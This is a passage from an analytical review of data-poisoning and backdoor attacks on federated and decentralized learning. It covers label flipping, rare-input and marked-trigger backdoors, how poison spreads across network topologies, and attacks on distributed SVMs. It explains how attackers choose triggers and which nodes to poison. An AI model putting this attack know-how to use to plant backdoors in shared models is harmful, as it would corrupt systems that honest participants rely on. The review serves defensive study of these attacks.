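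To illustrate the shift, suppose the input is one number, such as the width of the top stroke. It follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at +1 for 7s and at −1 for 1s, and the two digits are equally common. The best boundary is at 0, and the classifier gets 16% of each digit wrong. Relabelling 30% of the 7s as 1s moves the boundary to $\tfrac12 \ln 2.5$, or about 0.46. The classifier then gets 29% of the 7s and 7% of the 1s wrong, so the error on 7s nearly doubles while the overall error rises only from 16% to 18%. If the attacker had flipped the same number of labels at random across both digits, the boundary would have stayed at 0.

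These calculations describe the best possible classifier with unlimited data. A real network can do worse under random flips because, as Wang and colleagues note, large networks can memorise even randomly labelled data. Softmax regression can learn only straight boundaries, so if the true boundary is curved, random flips may shift the best-fitting line.

Label flips that are random at one node may not be random across the network. If the poisoned node has only 7s, only 7s are mislabelled, whatever labels the attacker substitutes. Peng and colleagues tested the same attack on shuffled data and on data split by digit. In both cases, one of ten nodes replaced every label $b$ with $9 - b$, which swaps 0 with 9, 1 with 8 and so on. With shuffled data, 90% of the labels for each digit stayed correct. The swap also runs in both directions, so the best boundary between a digit and its partner doesn't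 move. Softmax regression stayed near its normal accuracy, with plain averaging somewhat lower than the robust aggregators. When each node held a single digit, the poisoned node had every training image of its digit, so the network had no correctly labelled examples of that digit. Accuracy then fell well below the level without an attack under every aggregation rule they tried.

### Rare inputs

Early backdoor attacks on federated learning relied on model poisoning. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a classifier label green cars as frogs by scaling up the attacker's model so that it survived the averaging. Poisoned data alone had seemed too weak, because the server averages the attacker's model with many honest ones. Wang and colleagues argued in 2020 that data alone can be enough if the inputs are rare. They tested five tasks, starting each time from a partly or fully trained model:

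| Data | Rare inputs at the poisoned node | Attacker's label | Nodes (selected per round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 784 images of Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" | 200 (10) |
| EMNIST handwritten digits | 66 Swedish 7s | 1 | 3,383 (30) |
| ImageNet photographs | 268 images of people in traditional Cretan costume | a class chosen at random | 1,000 (10) |
| Tweets | 200 positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" | 1,948 (10) |
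| Reddit comments | an unflattering sentence about Athens, 100 times | the negative word that ends it | 80,000 (100) |

In the data-only version of the attack, the poisoned node mixes these inputs with ordinary ones and trains normally. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor was weak when the mixture contained too few rare images, and training on rare images alone also worked less well. In a further test, rare images alone did slightly better than a mixture.

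The attack works because its effect depends on the share of wrong labels among similar inputs, not across the whole dataset. The EMNIST set has 341,873 images, so about 34,000 should be 7s. If an attacker relabelled 66 ordinary 7s as 1s, only 0.2% of the labels on ordinary 7s would be wrong, and the classifier would still classify them as 7s. But if the attacker labels 66 Swedish 7s as 1s and no honest node has any Swedish 7s, all the labels on Swedish 7s are wrong, even though the 66 images are just 0.02% of the data.

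Correctly labelled 7s make the backdoor somewhat harder to insert. A Swedish 7 looks partly like other 7s, so the network has to use some of its capacity to tell the two styles apart. This may be why Wang and colleagues found it harder to insert the backdoor into a narrower version of their image network and into sentiment classifiers with smaller layers. However, these smaller networks were also less accurate on the main task, which limits their use as a defence.

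A short inequality from the same paper makes the point about distance precise. Suppose the attacker wants to change the output of one layer by a vector $c$ for a rare input $x$ while leaving it unchanged for an honest input $x'$. The change $\Delta$ in the layer's weights must then satisfy $\Delta x = c$ and $\Delta x' = 0$. Subtracting gives $\Delta(x - x') = c$, and hence

$$\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{\|c\|}{\|x - x'\|} .$$

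If the rare input is very close to an honest one, the weights have to change a lot. The inequality doesn't prove that a small change is enough when the two are far apart. Wang and colleagues also give an upper limit on the change required, but their proof only covers networks with a layer that has at least as many neurons as there are training samples, and few real networks have one.

The most direct evidence is the result mentioned earlier, that the backdoor weakened when honest nodes also had some of the rare inputs with correct labels. It weakened in all five tasks as the honest nodes' share of these inputs rose from none to half and then to nine tenths. The backdoor was still fairly strong at half, so a few correct examples somewhere in the network may not be enough to remove it.

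Wang and colleagues varied the frequency of attacks from every round to one round in a hundred. Less frequent attacks delayed the backdoor, but even rare ones worked if training went on long enough. Honest training between attacks is unlikely to undo what the poisoned node has added.

### Marked inputs

An attacker can create rare inputs instead of looking for them, by adding a mark such as the white square described earlier. The standard design, which gives all the marked images one label, comes from BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. Researchers usually measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of marked test images that receive the attacker's label.

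In softmax regression, training on honest data may do nothing to counteract what the classifier learns from a mark. Suppose the mark is a white pixel in a corner that is black, with the value 0, in every honest image. The gradient for that pixel's weights is the error vector times the pixel's value, which is zero for every honest sample, so honest nodes return these weights unchanged. If one of ten nodes is poisoned, averaging reduces each of its changes to a tenth, but nothing reverses them, and they add up over many rounds. The weights stop changing only when the classifier gives marked images the attacker's label with near certainty.

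A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. Honest images therefore also change the weights that detect the mark, and can gradually weaken the backdoor. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) collects figures from earlier papers, and these are consistent with this explanation. In the FCBA attack, 14 poisoned nodes used different parts of a mark. After 120 rounds of purely honest training, the attack success rate was still 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. MNIST images have blank borders, which photographs generally lack, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

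FCBA is a variant of the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, which Xie and colleagues designed for federated learning. They divided the mark into four pieces, gave one piece to each of four poisoned nodes, and used the whole mark at test time. They reported that splitting the mark was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than giving the whole mark to a single poisoned node. DBA became a standard test for defences.

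Comparing a mark divided among four nodes with a whole mark on one node is flawed because four nodes also send more poisoned models than one. Lian, Zeng and Wang examined 19 studies of such attacks and found none that compared divided and whole marks on the same number of poisoned nodes. They then made that comparison in 875 training runs. In the main experiment, 100 nodes held unevenly divided data, the server selected ten nodes per round, and the mark was four short bars in the top left corner. When every poisoned node used the whole mark, increasing their number from one to four raised the attack success rate by between 7.5 and 64.6 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and network. With 14 poisoned nodes, the gain reached 83.4 points.

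Dividing the mark among the same nodes mattered much less. When both versions were tuned equally, the effect ranged from a loss of 16.5 points to a gain of 18.5. Lian, Zeng and Wang also reproduced the original DBA result using scaled-up models, as in one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, which makes the attack model poisoning. After 100 honest rounds, the divided mark's success rate was still 8.5 points higher than that of a single node that had attacked once. But four nodes with the whole mark were 22.8 points above that single node. One node that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four nodes, so the divided mark's advantage came from attacking four times.

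Classifiers trained on pieces of the mark learn to respond to single pieces, not just the combination. Their response to their most effective single piece was a median of 86% of their success rate for the whole mark, compared with 19% for classifiers trained on the whole mark. None of the 60 classifiers trained on pieces in the main experiment needed all four, although 17 of them never properly learned the backdoor. The gradient explains this well, because each poisoned sample contains one piece, and its loss falls only if that piece alone is enough to produce the attacker's label. A defender who removes the response to the whole mark should therefore also test the pieces, which none of the 15 papers on attacks and defences in a separate sample had done.

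The position of the pieces also mattered. In additional runs that the researchers describe as exploratory, they moved the pieces to the four corners of the image, and the divided mark beat the whole one on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB by up to 18.5 points after 100 honest rounds. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned nodes made six passes through their data per round while the honest nodes made two, so the attack there was somewhat stronger than data poisoning alone.

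### A backdoor in a network without a server

Only one of the 19 studies used a network without a server. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha et al., 2026), which proposes a benchmark for such networks, still describes backdoor attacks on them as largely unexplored. Some of the most useful evidence comes from researchers who wanted knowledge from rare data to spread. *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning* (Sakarvadia, Hudson et al., 2025) examines how well all the nodes in a decentralized network learn from unusual data that only one of them has. This matters for honest data, for example when one hospital treats a disease that the others never see.

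For their unusual data, however, they used the BadNets design. They put a red square in the top left corner of 10% of one node's training images and relabeled those images as class 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. All the other data were clean and evenly mixed. In a network of 33 nodes with equal amounts of data, the marked images made up about 0.3% of the total. A language task used the same idea with number sequences, with a chosen number as the trigger. Each run lasted 40 rounds, and the researchers measured accuracy on ordinary and marked test data at every node, averaged over the rounds.

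Their accuracy on marked images is nearly the same measure as the attack success rate, except that they also counted marked images that already belonged to class 0. On CIFAR-10, even a good classifier without a backdoor would therefore score about 10%.

The backdoor spread less well than ordinary knowledge under every standard way of averaging. In a 64-node example on CIFAR-10, all the nodes learned to classify ordinary images, but only those near the source learned the response to the red square well. When the researchers tried each of the four highest-degree nodes as the source, the backdoor reached fewer nodes from the less connected ones. It spread further in networks with more links per node, and less far in networks made up of tight communities with few links between them.

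Sakarvadia and colleagues then changed the averaging to help unusual data spread. In one version, node $i$ gives the model from neighbour $j$ the weight

$$\frac{e^{d_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{d_k/\tau}} ,$$

where $d_j$ is the neighbour's degree, the sum covers node $i$ and all its neighbours, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Another version replaces the degree with betweenness, a measure of how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Compared with the standard rules, these methods raised accuracy on the unusual data by 123% on average, which means that they more than doubled it. They did so with little or no loss on ordinary data, and even did better than averaging all the nodes' models equally.

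The formula helps explain the size of the gain. With $\tau = 0.1$, one extra link multiplies a node's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so each node practically copies the model of the best-connected node in its neighbourhood. Equal averaging over 33 nodes gives the source a weight of only 3% in each round, while this rule can give a well-connected source almost 100%. The main experiments placed the unusual data on well-connected nodes, where the rule helps most. Sakarvadia and colleagues acknowledge that their methods spread malicious data as well as benign data, and recommend safeguards to remove unwanted samples.

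The results for marked inputs apply almost directly to poisoning, because an attacker would use the same training data and the averaging works the same way whatever the intent. They probably understate the threat, since a real attacker could mark more than 10% of a node's images, poison several nodes or continue for more than 40 rounds. The score also combines speed with final accuracy, so a low value at a distant node may mean only that the backdoor had not reached it yet.

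The results apply less well to flipped labels on ordinary images. Every honest node would have correctly labelled 7s to counter a neighbour's flipped ones, but no honest image contained the red square. The experiment also didn't test rare honest data, although it was meant to show how knowledge from such data spreads. That knowledge may spread more easily than the backdoor did, because a correctly labelled photograph of an unfamiliar airliner agrees with what the classifier has already learned about wings and tails, while the red square has to override the rest of the image.

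## How does poison at one node reach the others?

An honest node can acquire a backdoor without ever training on a marked image, because poisoned samples at other nodes can affect the models it receives. In the earlier line A–B–C, suppose A has some bad samples. Training on them moves A's parameters away from where clean data would have taken them. A sends its model to B, which gives it a weight of one third, so B's model moves by a third of A's change. B then trains on its own clean data and sends its model to C, which also gives it a weight of one third, so C's model moves by about a ninth of A's original change. This happens even though the bad samples stay at A, A and C exchange nothing, and B follows the procedure correctly.

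A adds new changes every round while the old ones are still spreading. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) describes both processes with a single linear equation.

### A linear model of the spread

Imagine two training runs with the same starting parameters, the same division of the data and the same random choices. In one run every node is honest, and in the other an attacker controls some of them. A node's deviation is the difference between its models in the two runs. Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that in every round each poisoned node adds the same push to the model it sends, a vector of length $\alpha$ in a fixed direction. All the deviations then lie along that direction, and one number per node is enough to describe them. If $d_t$ is the list of these numbers after $t$ rounds, then

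$$d_{t+1} = W d_t + \alpha\, W \mathbf{1}_B ,$$

where $W$ is the mixing matrix and $\mathbf{1}_B$ is a list with a 1 for each poisoned node and a 0 for each honest one. The term $W d_t$ averages the existing deviations once more. The term $\alpha\, W \mathbf{1}_B$ is the fresh push, which reaches each node in proportion to the weight that it gives to poisoned nodes.

Both runs start from the same parameters, so $d_0 = 0$. After one round the deviation is $\alpha W \mathbf{1}_B$, and after two it is $\alpha (W \mathbf{1}_B + W^2 \mathbf{1}_B)$. After $T$ rounds,

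$$d_T = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} W^t\, \mathbf{1}_B .$$

The latest push has gone through one round of averaging, hence the single factor $W$, and the oldest has gone through $T$. The sum without the factor $\alpha$ is the node's exposure. (An attacker can also use the average exposure of the honest nodes as a score for choosing which nodes to poison.)

Each entry of $W^t$ is the sum of the weights of all $t$-step routes from one node to another, where staying at a node counts as a step. A push from A can reach C in three steps by three routes. It can stay at A and then move twice, with weight $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac{2}{27}$. It can move to B, stay there for a step and then move to C, with weight $\tfrac{1}{27}$. Or it can move twice and then stay at C, with weight $\tfrac{2}{27}$. So after three rounds, $\tfrac{5}{27}$ of the push is at C, a little under a fifth.

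### Three nodes over two rounds

If A is the poisoned node, then $\mathbf{1}_B = (1, 0, 0)$, and two rounds of averaging give

$$W\mathbf{1}_B = \left(\tfrac23, \tfrac13, 0\right), \qquad W^2\mathbf{1}_B = \left(\tfrac59, \tfrac13, \tfrac19\right).$$

After two rounds, the middle node, B, has accumulated a deviation of $\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, and the far end, C, has accumulated $0 + \tfrac19 = \tfrac19$. B's model has deviated six times as far as C's.

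If the middle node is poisoned instead, both ends give it a weight of one third, so $W\mathbf{1}_B = (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. Averaging three equal numbers leaves them unchanged, so the next round adds another third and each honest node accumulates $\tfrac23$. On a complete graph, where all three nodes are directly linked and every weight is $\tfrac13$, the result is the same whichever node is poisoned.

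The three exposures add up to 2 in each of these cases, if the poisoned node's own is included, because averaging preserves the total.

### Early and eventual exposure

The sixfold difference between B and C doesn't last. With A poisoned, the exposures develop as follows:

| Rounds | Middle node B | Far end C | C as a share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 17% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 30% |
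| 10 | 3.33 | 2.35 | 71% |
| 30 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 90% |

In the early rounds, C falls almost one push behind B. After that, both gain a third of a push per round, so the gap stays the same.

The reason is that repeated Metropolis averaging on a connected graph brings all the values to their common average, as it did with the 9 that started at A. Each new value is an average of old ones that includes the node's own, so the gap between the largest and the smallest shrinks to zero. Each push is therefore eventually shared equally among the $n$ nodes, and every entry of $W^t$ approaches $1/n$. With $m$ poisoned nodes, each node's deviation eventually grows by $\alpha m/n$ per round whether the network is a line, a ring or a complete graph, so in this model the graph mainly determines how soon the exposure arrives.

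A push can take many rounds to spread, however. On a ring, each node gives a third of the weight to itself and a third to each neighbour, so a push spreads like a random walk that stays put, steps left or steps right with equal chance. Its typical distance from the source after $t$ rounds is $\sqrt{2t/3}$, which is only about 4.5 nodes after 30 rounds. Reaching ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. On a ring of 50 nodes, only about two trillionths of the push reaches the far side after 25 rounds, and the broadest differences around the ring take roughly 130 rounds to halve. Gabrielli and Tolomei train for 30 rounds in their main experiments, so on a ring of that size nearly all the exposure would be early exposure.

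The equal shares also depend on the columns of $W$ summing to 1. With the plain neighbourhood averages described earlier, a push from B on the three-node line eventually shifts every model by 3/7 of the push, while a push from A shifts every model by 2/7. The graph therefore affects the eventual rate as well as the delay.

### What the linear model leaves out

The equation has no term that removes a deviation, so deviations grow without limit under a constant attack. Gabrielli and Tolomei acknowledge that they ignore training dynamics beyond the averaging step, including differences between the nodes' data. Three omissions matter most for poisoned samples.

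Honest training can partly reverse the effect of poison. If B's model has moved toward calling 7s 1s, B's correctly labelled 7s produce larger gradients than before, and these reverse part of the change before B sends its model to C. The size of this correction depends on the poison. In the earlier softmax example of a white corner pixel, honest training does not change that pixel's weights at all, so poisoned changes to them spread exactly as the averaging term describes.

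The push isn't constant either, because the error vector shrinks as the model learns the attacker's label and grows again when averaging with honest neighbours weakens the backdoor. In the corner-pixel example, the poisoned node therefore keeps pushing until all the nodes have the full backdoor, however many there are, and then almost stops. Under these ideal conditions, more distant nodes take longer to acquire the backdoor but eventually have it at full strength.

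Finally, nodes differ in how strongly they counteract an attack because they hold different data. A node with thousands of examples of the digit 0 strongly counteracts an attack on that digit, while a node with none cannot counteract it. The matrix $W$ contains only link weights, so the exposure calculated from it is the same for two nodes in equivalent positions, whatever data they hold.

Gabrielli and Tolomei checked the model on 50 nodes in ten tightly linked groups joined in a ring. They tried four sets of poisoned nodes with different calculated exposures and measured how far the honest models drifted from those of a clean run. Sets with higher exposure caused more drift. This supports the model, but the test conditions were favourable. The poisoned nodes added a fixed vector, 64 times as long as the first model they had attacked with, to everything they sent. The equation assumes exactly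 this kind of model poisoning, and honest training probably had little influence against a push this large.

Results from *CACTUS* (2026), which designs a backdoor with correctly labelled samples, show that factors other than exposure can matter a lot. Enlarging a fully connected network from 20 to 50 nodes reduced the attack success rate from 33.7% to 6.0% in one setting, but only from 95.1% to 92.0% in another. Exposure can't explain this difference, because in a fully connected network it depends only on the number of nodes and how many of them are poisoned. *CACTUS* suggests that the difference arises because the nodes' models drift further apart when they have more parameters, which may hinder the backdoor's spread in a large network.

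### Does the damage fade with distance?

*Resilience of Wireless Ad Hoc Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks* (Tezuka, Ochiai and colleagues, 2022) reports an early measurement of how poison spreads between nodes. In wireless ad hoc federated learning, a form of decentralized learning, vehicles or phones exchange models with any devices in radio range. The experiment used a fixed line of ten nodes, numbered 0 to 9, and about 90% of each node's images showed the digit that matched its number. After 500 rounds of honest training, an attacker joined one end of the line, sent its neighbour the same false model in every round, and left after round 2,000.

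Sending a frozen model is model poisoning, although three of the four false models were trained on mislabelled digits, for instance with the labels 4 and 9 swapped. The fourth had random parameters. Before the attack, the nodes were about 88% to 92% accurate. During the attack, accuracy fell at the one to three nodes nearest the attacker, while the rest of the line reached more than 90%.

One false model had learned to classify 0s as 6s. The attacker placed it next to node 9, at the opposite end of the network from node 0, the only node with many 0s. Node 9 then misclassified 0s as several other digits. Node 6 became slightly less likely to predict 0, and node 4 showed no effect.

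Tezuka and colleagues explain the fading as a balance between averaging and training. Averaging pulls a node's model toward its neighbours' models, and training pulls it toward a model that fits the node's own data. If the nodes only averaged, all ten would converge to the false model. Because they also train, each model settles where the two pulls cancel out.

They don't specify how strong the training pull is, but a simple assumption gives a formula for the fading. Suppose that training removes a fraction $k$ of a node's deviation in each round. Averaging moves the model of the node $h$ steps from the attacker by $\tfrac{\lambda}{3}(\delta_{h-1} + \delta_{h+1} - 2\delta_h)$, where $\delta_h$ is its deviation and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the nodes average. On a long line, the two changes cancel if each step multiplies the deviation by a number $r$ below 1 that satisfies

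$$r + \frac1r = 2 + \frac{3k}{\lambda} .$$

With no training pull, $k = 0$ and $r = 1$, so the deviation does not fade with distance from the attacker. Tezuka and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$. With that value, a pull of one sixtieth per round gives $r = 1/2$, which leaves an eighth of the deviation three steps from the attacker. With full averaging, $\lambda = 1$, the same pull gives $r = 0.8$ and leaves about half after three steps. The resilience of the wireless network may therefore be due in large part to its unusually weak averaging, which would also slow the spread of useful knowledge.

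The parameters on the line changed more than the accuracies suggest. With the swapped-label models, every node's first-layer weights moved toward the false model, and their distance from it fell by almost half. Yet the distant nodes still classified well. Many different sets of parameters can give the same answers, so a deviation in parameters need not do damage. In addition, the swapped-label models had learned the other eight digits correctly from the whole training set. Nodes with mostly one digit could have benefited from them, which may be why the network often ended up more accurate after the attack than without one. (Tezuka and colleagues suggest instead that the disturbance helped training find a better solution.)

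### How far do backdoors travel?

Gabrielli and Tolomei measured a backdoor's attack success rate at each node of a ring with one poisoned node. The backdoor survived only a limited number of steps from that node. They used the BadNets design, which in their standard setup adds a white square to the corner of a fifth of the poisoned node's MNIST images. That corner is nearly always black in honest images, so honest training has little direct effect on the model's response to the square. If the ring run also lasted their usual 30 rounds, the short time may therefore explain the fading better than honest training does. In their other networks, the backdoor often spread through honest nodes and, after several rounds, became substantial at honest nodes with no direct link to a poisoned one.

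*DBA-DFL* (2025) shows that attackers can use the fading to estimate the distance between two poisoned nodes on a ring or a grid. A neural network trained on how well the backdoor worked over the first 100 rounds predicted this distance accurately. When the nodes were far apart, though, the signal became too weak to distinguish from that of a node that wasn't attacking.

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a smaller and better-connected network, with 16 nodes that each had three neighbours. The nodes trained on CIFAR-10 photographs divided unevenly among them. One attacker marked 30% of its images with a small square and changed their labels. Its three direct neighbours acquired the backdoor first, and their attack success rate eventually exceeded 80%. The average over all honest nodes rose later and reached about 60%. A single node thus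 compromised most of the network, and the backdoor faded far less than the damage on Tezuka and colleagues' line.

These figures probably overstate what poisoned data alone would do, because the attacker ignored its neighbours' models when averaging. Biswas and colleagues chose this behaviour because it makes the attack more effective. A node that only had poisoned data would still average in the models of its honest neighbours, which would dilute its backdoor each round.

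The experiment also tested what happens when honest nodes reject some of the attacker's models. In the linear model, rejecting half of them would halve the exposure, but in the experiment the average attack success rate still reached 55%. It reached 34% when the nodes rejected three quarters. Attack success is clearly not proportional to exposure. Once a marked image gets the attacker's label, pushing the classifier further in the same direction makes no difference to that image.

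Sakarvadia and colleagues compared networks of 8 to 64 nodes and found that, under the standard averaging rules, the backdoor spread less well in larger ones. This would be expected, because in a larger network one poisoned node has a smaller eventual share, $1/n$, and the distances between nodes are longer. But the researchers divided a fixed dataset among the nodes, so the source in a larger network also had fewer marked images, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

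### After the attack stops

If the poisoned nodes stop attacking, the linear model predicts that the existing deviations will spread evenly across the network and remain forever, because averaging preserves their total. Any decline must come from honest training. Biswas and colleagues paused their attack from round 100 to round 180. The average attack success rate fell by only 30 percentage points during the pause and rose again quickly once the attack resumed.

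Tezuka and colleagues' nodes regained accuracy much faster, with all ten at 91% to 95% by the last 50 of the 500 rounds after the attacker left. A possible explanation is that correctly labelled 4s and 9s directly counteract a model's confusion between them, whereas honest photographs without the mark affect the model's response to the mark only indirectly. Bouchiha et al. also found that backdoors persist in decentralized networks. They attribute this to errors in each node's averaging that accumulate and pass from neighbour to neighbour, so a node may receive the backdoor again from neighbours that acquired it earlier.

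## What do distributed support vector machines show about network shape and security?

With neural networks, the effect of the links between participants is hard to separate from the effects of random starting parameters, uneven data and early stopping. A support vector machine (SVM) is simpler because its training problem has a single best set of weights. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, trained SVMs on small networks of different shapes and measured how much damage the same attacker did to each.

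An SVM separates two classes, with the labels +1 and −1. It gives each input the score $w \cdot x + b$ and answers with the sign of the score. For inputs made of two numbers, the boundary between the answers is a straight line. Samples with a score of exactly 1 or −1 lie at a distance of $1/\|w\|$ from this line, so short weight vectors leave a wide margin on both sides. Training looks for a wide margin and few violations of it:

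$$\min_{w,b}\; \tfrac12 \|w\|^2 + C_l \sum_n \big[1 - y_n (w \cdot x_n + b)\big]_+ .$$

The brackets $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turn negative values into zero, and $C_l$ sets how heavily violations are penalized. This penalty is the hinge loss. For a sample labeled +1, the hinge loss before weighting by $C_l$ is 0 at a score of 2, 0.6 at a score of 0.4, and 4 at a score of −3.

### One line for every node

The distributed version comes from Forero, Cano and Giannakis (2010), in *Consensus-Based Distributed Support Vector Machines*, who wanted to train an SVM without moving the samples to a central machine. Each of the $V$ nodes has its own line, given by $w_v$ and $b_v$, and fits it to its own samples. A constraint requires neighbours to have the same line:

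$$\min \; \tfrac12 \sum_v \|w_v\|^2 + V C_l \sum_{v,n} \big[1 - y_{vn}(w_v \cdot x_{vn} + b_v)\big]_+ \quad \text{with } w_v = w_u,\; b_v = b_u \text{ for neighbours } u, v.$$

On a connected graph, these constraints give all the nodes the same line. With $w$ and $b$ as the common values, the expression becomes $V$ times the ordinary SVM problem on the pooled data. Without an attack, the links therefore affect only how the nodes reach the solution.

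### The game between learner and attacker

Zhang and Zhu's attacker holds $V_a$ of the nodes and changes each input $x$ there to $x - \delta$, leaving the label alone. The hinge loss of a changed sample is then

$$\big[1 - y(w \cdot x + b) + y\, w \cdot \delta\big]_+ .$$

To raise the loss, the attacker shifts positive samples against the direction of $w$ and negative samples along it, moving both toward the wrong side of the line. If a sample already has a positive loss, shifting it by a length $\ell$ in the best direction adds $\ell \|w\|$ to that loss.

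At each poisoned node, the squared lengths of all the attacker's shifts can total at most $C_\delta$. The attacker also incurs a penalty of $C_a$ for each entry changed. An entry is one number in an input, such as the brightness of one pixel.

The learner minimizes the margin and error terms, while the attacker maximizes the same terms minus the cost of the changes. This cost depends only on $\delta$, so subtracting it from the learner's objective as well does not affect the learner's choices. The two sides then share one objective function, which the learner minimizes and the attacker maximizes. This is a minimax problem, the standard form of a zero-sum game.

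Zhang and Zhu simplify the game in two ways. They replace the number of changed entries by the sum of the sizes of the changes, $\|\delta\|_1$, which makes the function convex for the learner and concave for the attacker. By a theorem of von Neumann, it then makes no difference who moves first, and a saddle point exists at which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. They also combine all the shifts at a node into one vector $\delta_v$, with $\|\delta_v\|^2 \le C_\delta$. The attacker's part of the function becomes

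$$\sum_{v \text{ poisoned}} \big( V_a C_l\, w_v \cdot \delta_v - C_a \|\delta_v\|_1 \big),$$

and the hinge losses use the original inputs again. An entry is now worth changing only if its weight satisfies $V_a C_l |w_i| > C_a$. This is why a high enough cost stops the attack completely.

The second simplification is flawed because its published proof requires a limit on the sum of the shifts' lengths. The stated budget instead limits the sum of their squares, which allows a larger total length. With a budget of 100, the attacker could move one sample by 10, for a total length of 10, or a hundred samples by 1 each, for a total of 100. The simplified game permits only a total of 10. The experiments use the simplified game, so their attacker is weaker than the one originally described.

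### Taking turns

The algorithm uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard way to split a problem with shared constraints among many machines. Write $r_v$ for the list of $w_v$ and $b_v$. Every round has four steps:

1. At each poisoned node, the attacker calculates the shift $\delta_v$ that does the most damage to the node's current line, net of its cost.
2. Every node calculates how strongly each of its samples should pull on the line. It then computes a new $r_v$ from these pulls, its own and its neighbours' previous lines, and a correction for past disagreement. At a poisoned node, the attacker's shift enters this sum too.
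3. Every node sends $r_v$ to its neighbours.
4. Every node adds its latest disagreement to a running total, $\alpha_v \leftarrow \alpha_v + \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_u (r_v - r_u)$, where $u$ runs over its neighbours and $\eta$ is a fixed step size.

This method differs from the averaging described earlier because it keeps a running total. If a node's model keeps differing from its neighbours' models, the node's correction grows until either its model or theirs changes to bring them into agreement.

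### Experiments on size and links

Zhang and Zhu used three datasets. "Rand" consists of points from two round, bell-shaped distributions centred at (1, 1) and (3, 3). "Spam" is a public collection of e-mails, and the third contains images of the digits 2 and 9 from MNIST. They repeated each topology experiment 20 times with different samples and reported the average share of test samples that the network misclassified. Guessing would misclassify 50% on average if the two classes were equally common.

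To compare networks of different sizes, the researchers divided 180 training samples among one, three or six nodes. The attacker controlled every node and had the same total budget in each network, which was $10^5$ for Rand and MNIST.

| Network | Error on Rand | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| One central machine | 41.7% | 44.3% |
| 3 nodes, fully connected | 42.2% | 45.3% |
| 6 nodes, fully connected | 43.6% | 46.3% |
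| 6 nodes in a ring | 44.2% | 46.9% |

Without an attack, the errors were about 8.5% on Rand and 15% on MNIST, and barely differed between networks. On Spam, the attack raised the error to 37.1% on the central machine and 45.7% on six fully connected nodes.

Zhang and Zhu conclude that networks with fewer nodes and more links per node are more secure. The networks rank in the same order on Rand and MNIST, but the extra links reduced the error by only about half a percentage point. The attack was so strong that every network's error rate was close to that of random guessing, so the rates could not differ much. A weaker attack, or one on only some of the nodes, would have been a better test of the links' effect.

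### Experiments on balance and position

In a second set of experiments, the attacker controlled only one of six nodes, and the differences were larger. The two networks compared had five links each. In the network Zhang and Zhu call "unbalanced", node 1 had five neighbours and the others had one each, so it was a star. In the "balanced" network, four nodes had two neighbours and two had one, so it must have been a line if it was connected.

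| Node under attack | Rand | Spam | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the star | 43.4% | 43.4% | 46.7% |
| Outer node of the star | 35.5% | 39.9% | 41.9% |
| Node with two neighbours on the line | 36.0% | 41.7% | 43.4% |
| End of the line | 28.1% | 36.6% | 33.5% |
| No attack (both networks) | 8.5% | 16–17% | 14% |

In both networks, attacking the node with more neighbours did more damage on all three datasets. Zhang and Zhu also conclude that balanced networks are more secure, because the star did worse than the line whether the attacker chose the best-connected or the least-connected node.

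That conclusion rests on one pair of graphs, which differ in more than balance. Poison needs two exchanges to reach every node from an outer node of the star, but five from the end of the line. These two starting nodes have the same degree, yet the errors differ by 3 to 8 points, so a node's own degree cannot be the full explanation. A ring would have been a better comparison for balance, because all its nodes have the same degree.

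*Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries* (Zhang and Zhu, 2017) compares four networks: a six-node ring, an uneven network with the same average degree, six fully connected nodes and three fully connected nodes. The two fully connected networks had lower errors under attack than the other two. However, the attacker controlled one node in the three-node network and two in each of the others, with the same budget per node. This let the attacker change the same number of samples in every network, but doubled the total budget in the larger ones.

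### Why links can both protect and endanger

More links per node made a network safer, but within a network, the nodes with many links were the most dangerous ones for an attacker to compromise.

The effect of an attack on an honest node depends on how many of its neighbours are honest. The centre of the star is dangerous in an attacker's hands because it is each outer node's only neighbour, so none of the outer nodes then receives an honest model. If the attacker holds an outer node instead, only the centre receives the poisoned model, along with four honest ones. In a fully connected network of six, the poisoned node has five neighbours, as the centre of the star does, but each of those neighbours also receives four honest models.

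The update formula gives a rough idea of the speed. Suppose the attacker's shift applies a push $p$ to a node with $d$ neighbours, and set $\eta = 1$ as in the experiments. Leaving aside the response of the samples, the node's weights move by $p/(1+2d)$ in that round. In the next round, a neighbour with $d'$ neighbours of its own moves by

$$\frac{2p}{(1+2d)(1+2d')} .$$

In the star, a poisoned centre moves each of the five honest outer nodes by $2p/33$, while a poisoned outer node moves only the centre by that amount. The poisoned centre itself moves by $p/11$, compared with $p/3$ for a poisoned outer node, because it gives weight to more neighbours.

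A "safer" node here is one whose capture does less harm to the whole network. The findings don't show that a node with few neighbours is less likely to learn a bad classifier. An outer node of a star, for example, has only the centre as a neighbour, and is in a very bad position if the centre is poisoned.

### The exact solution does not depend on the links

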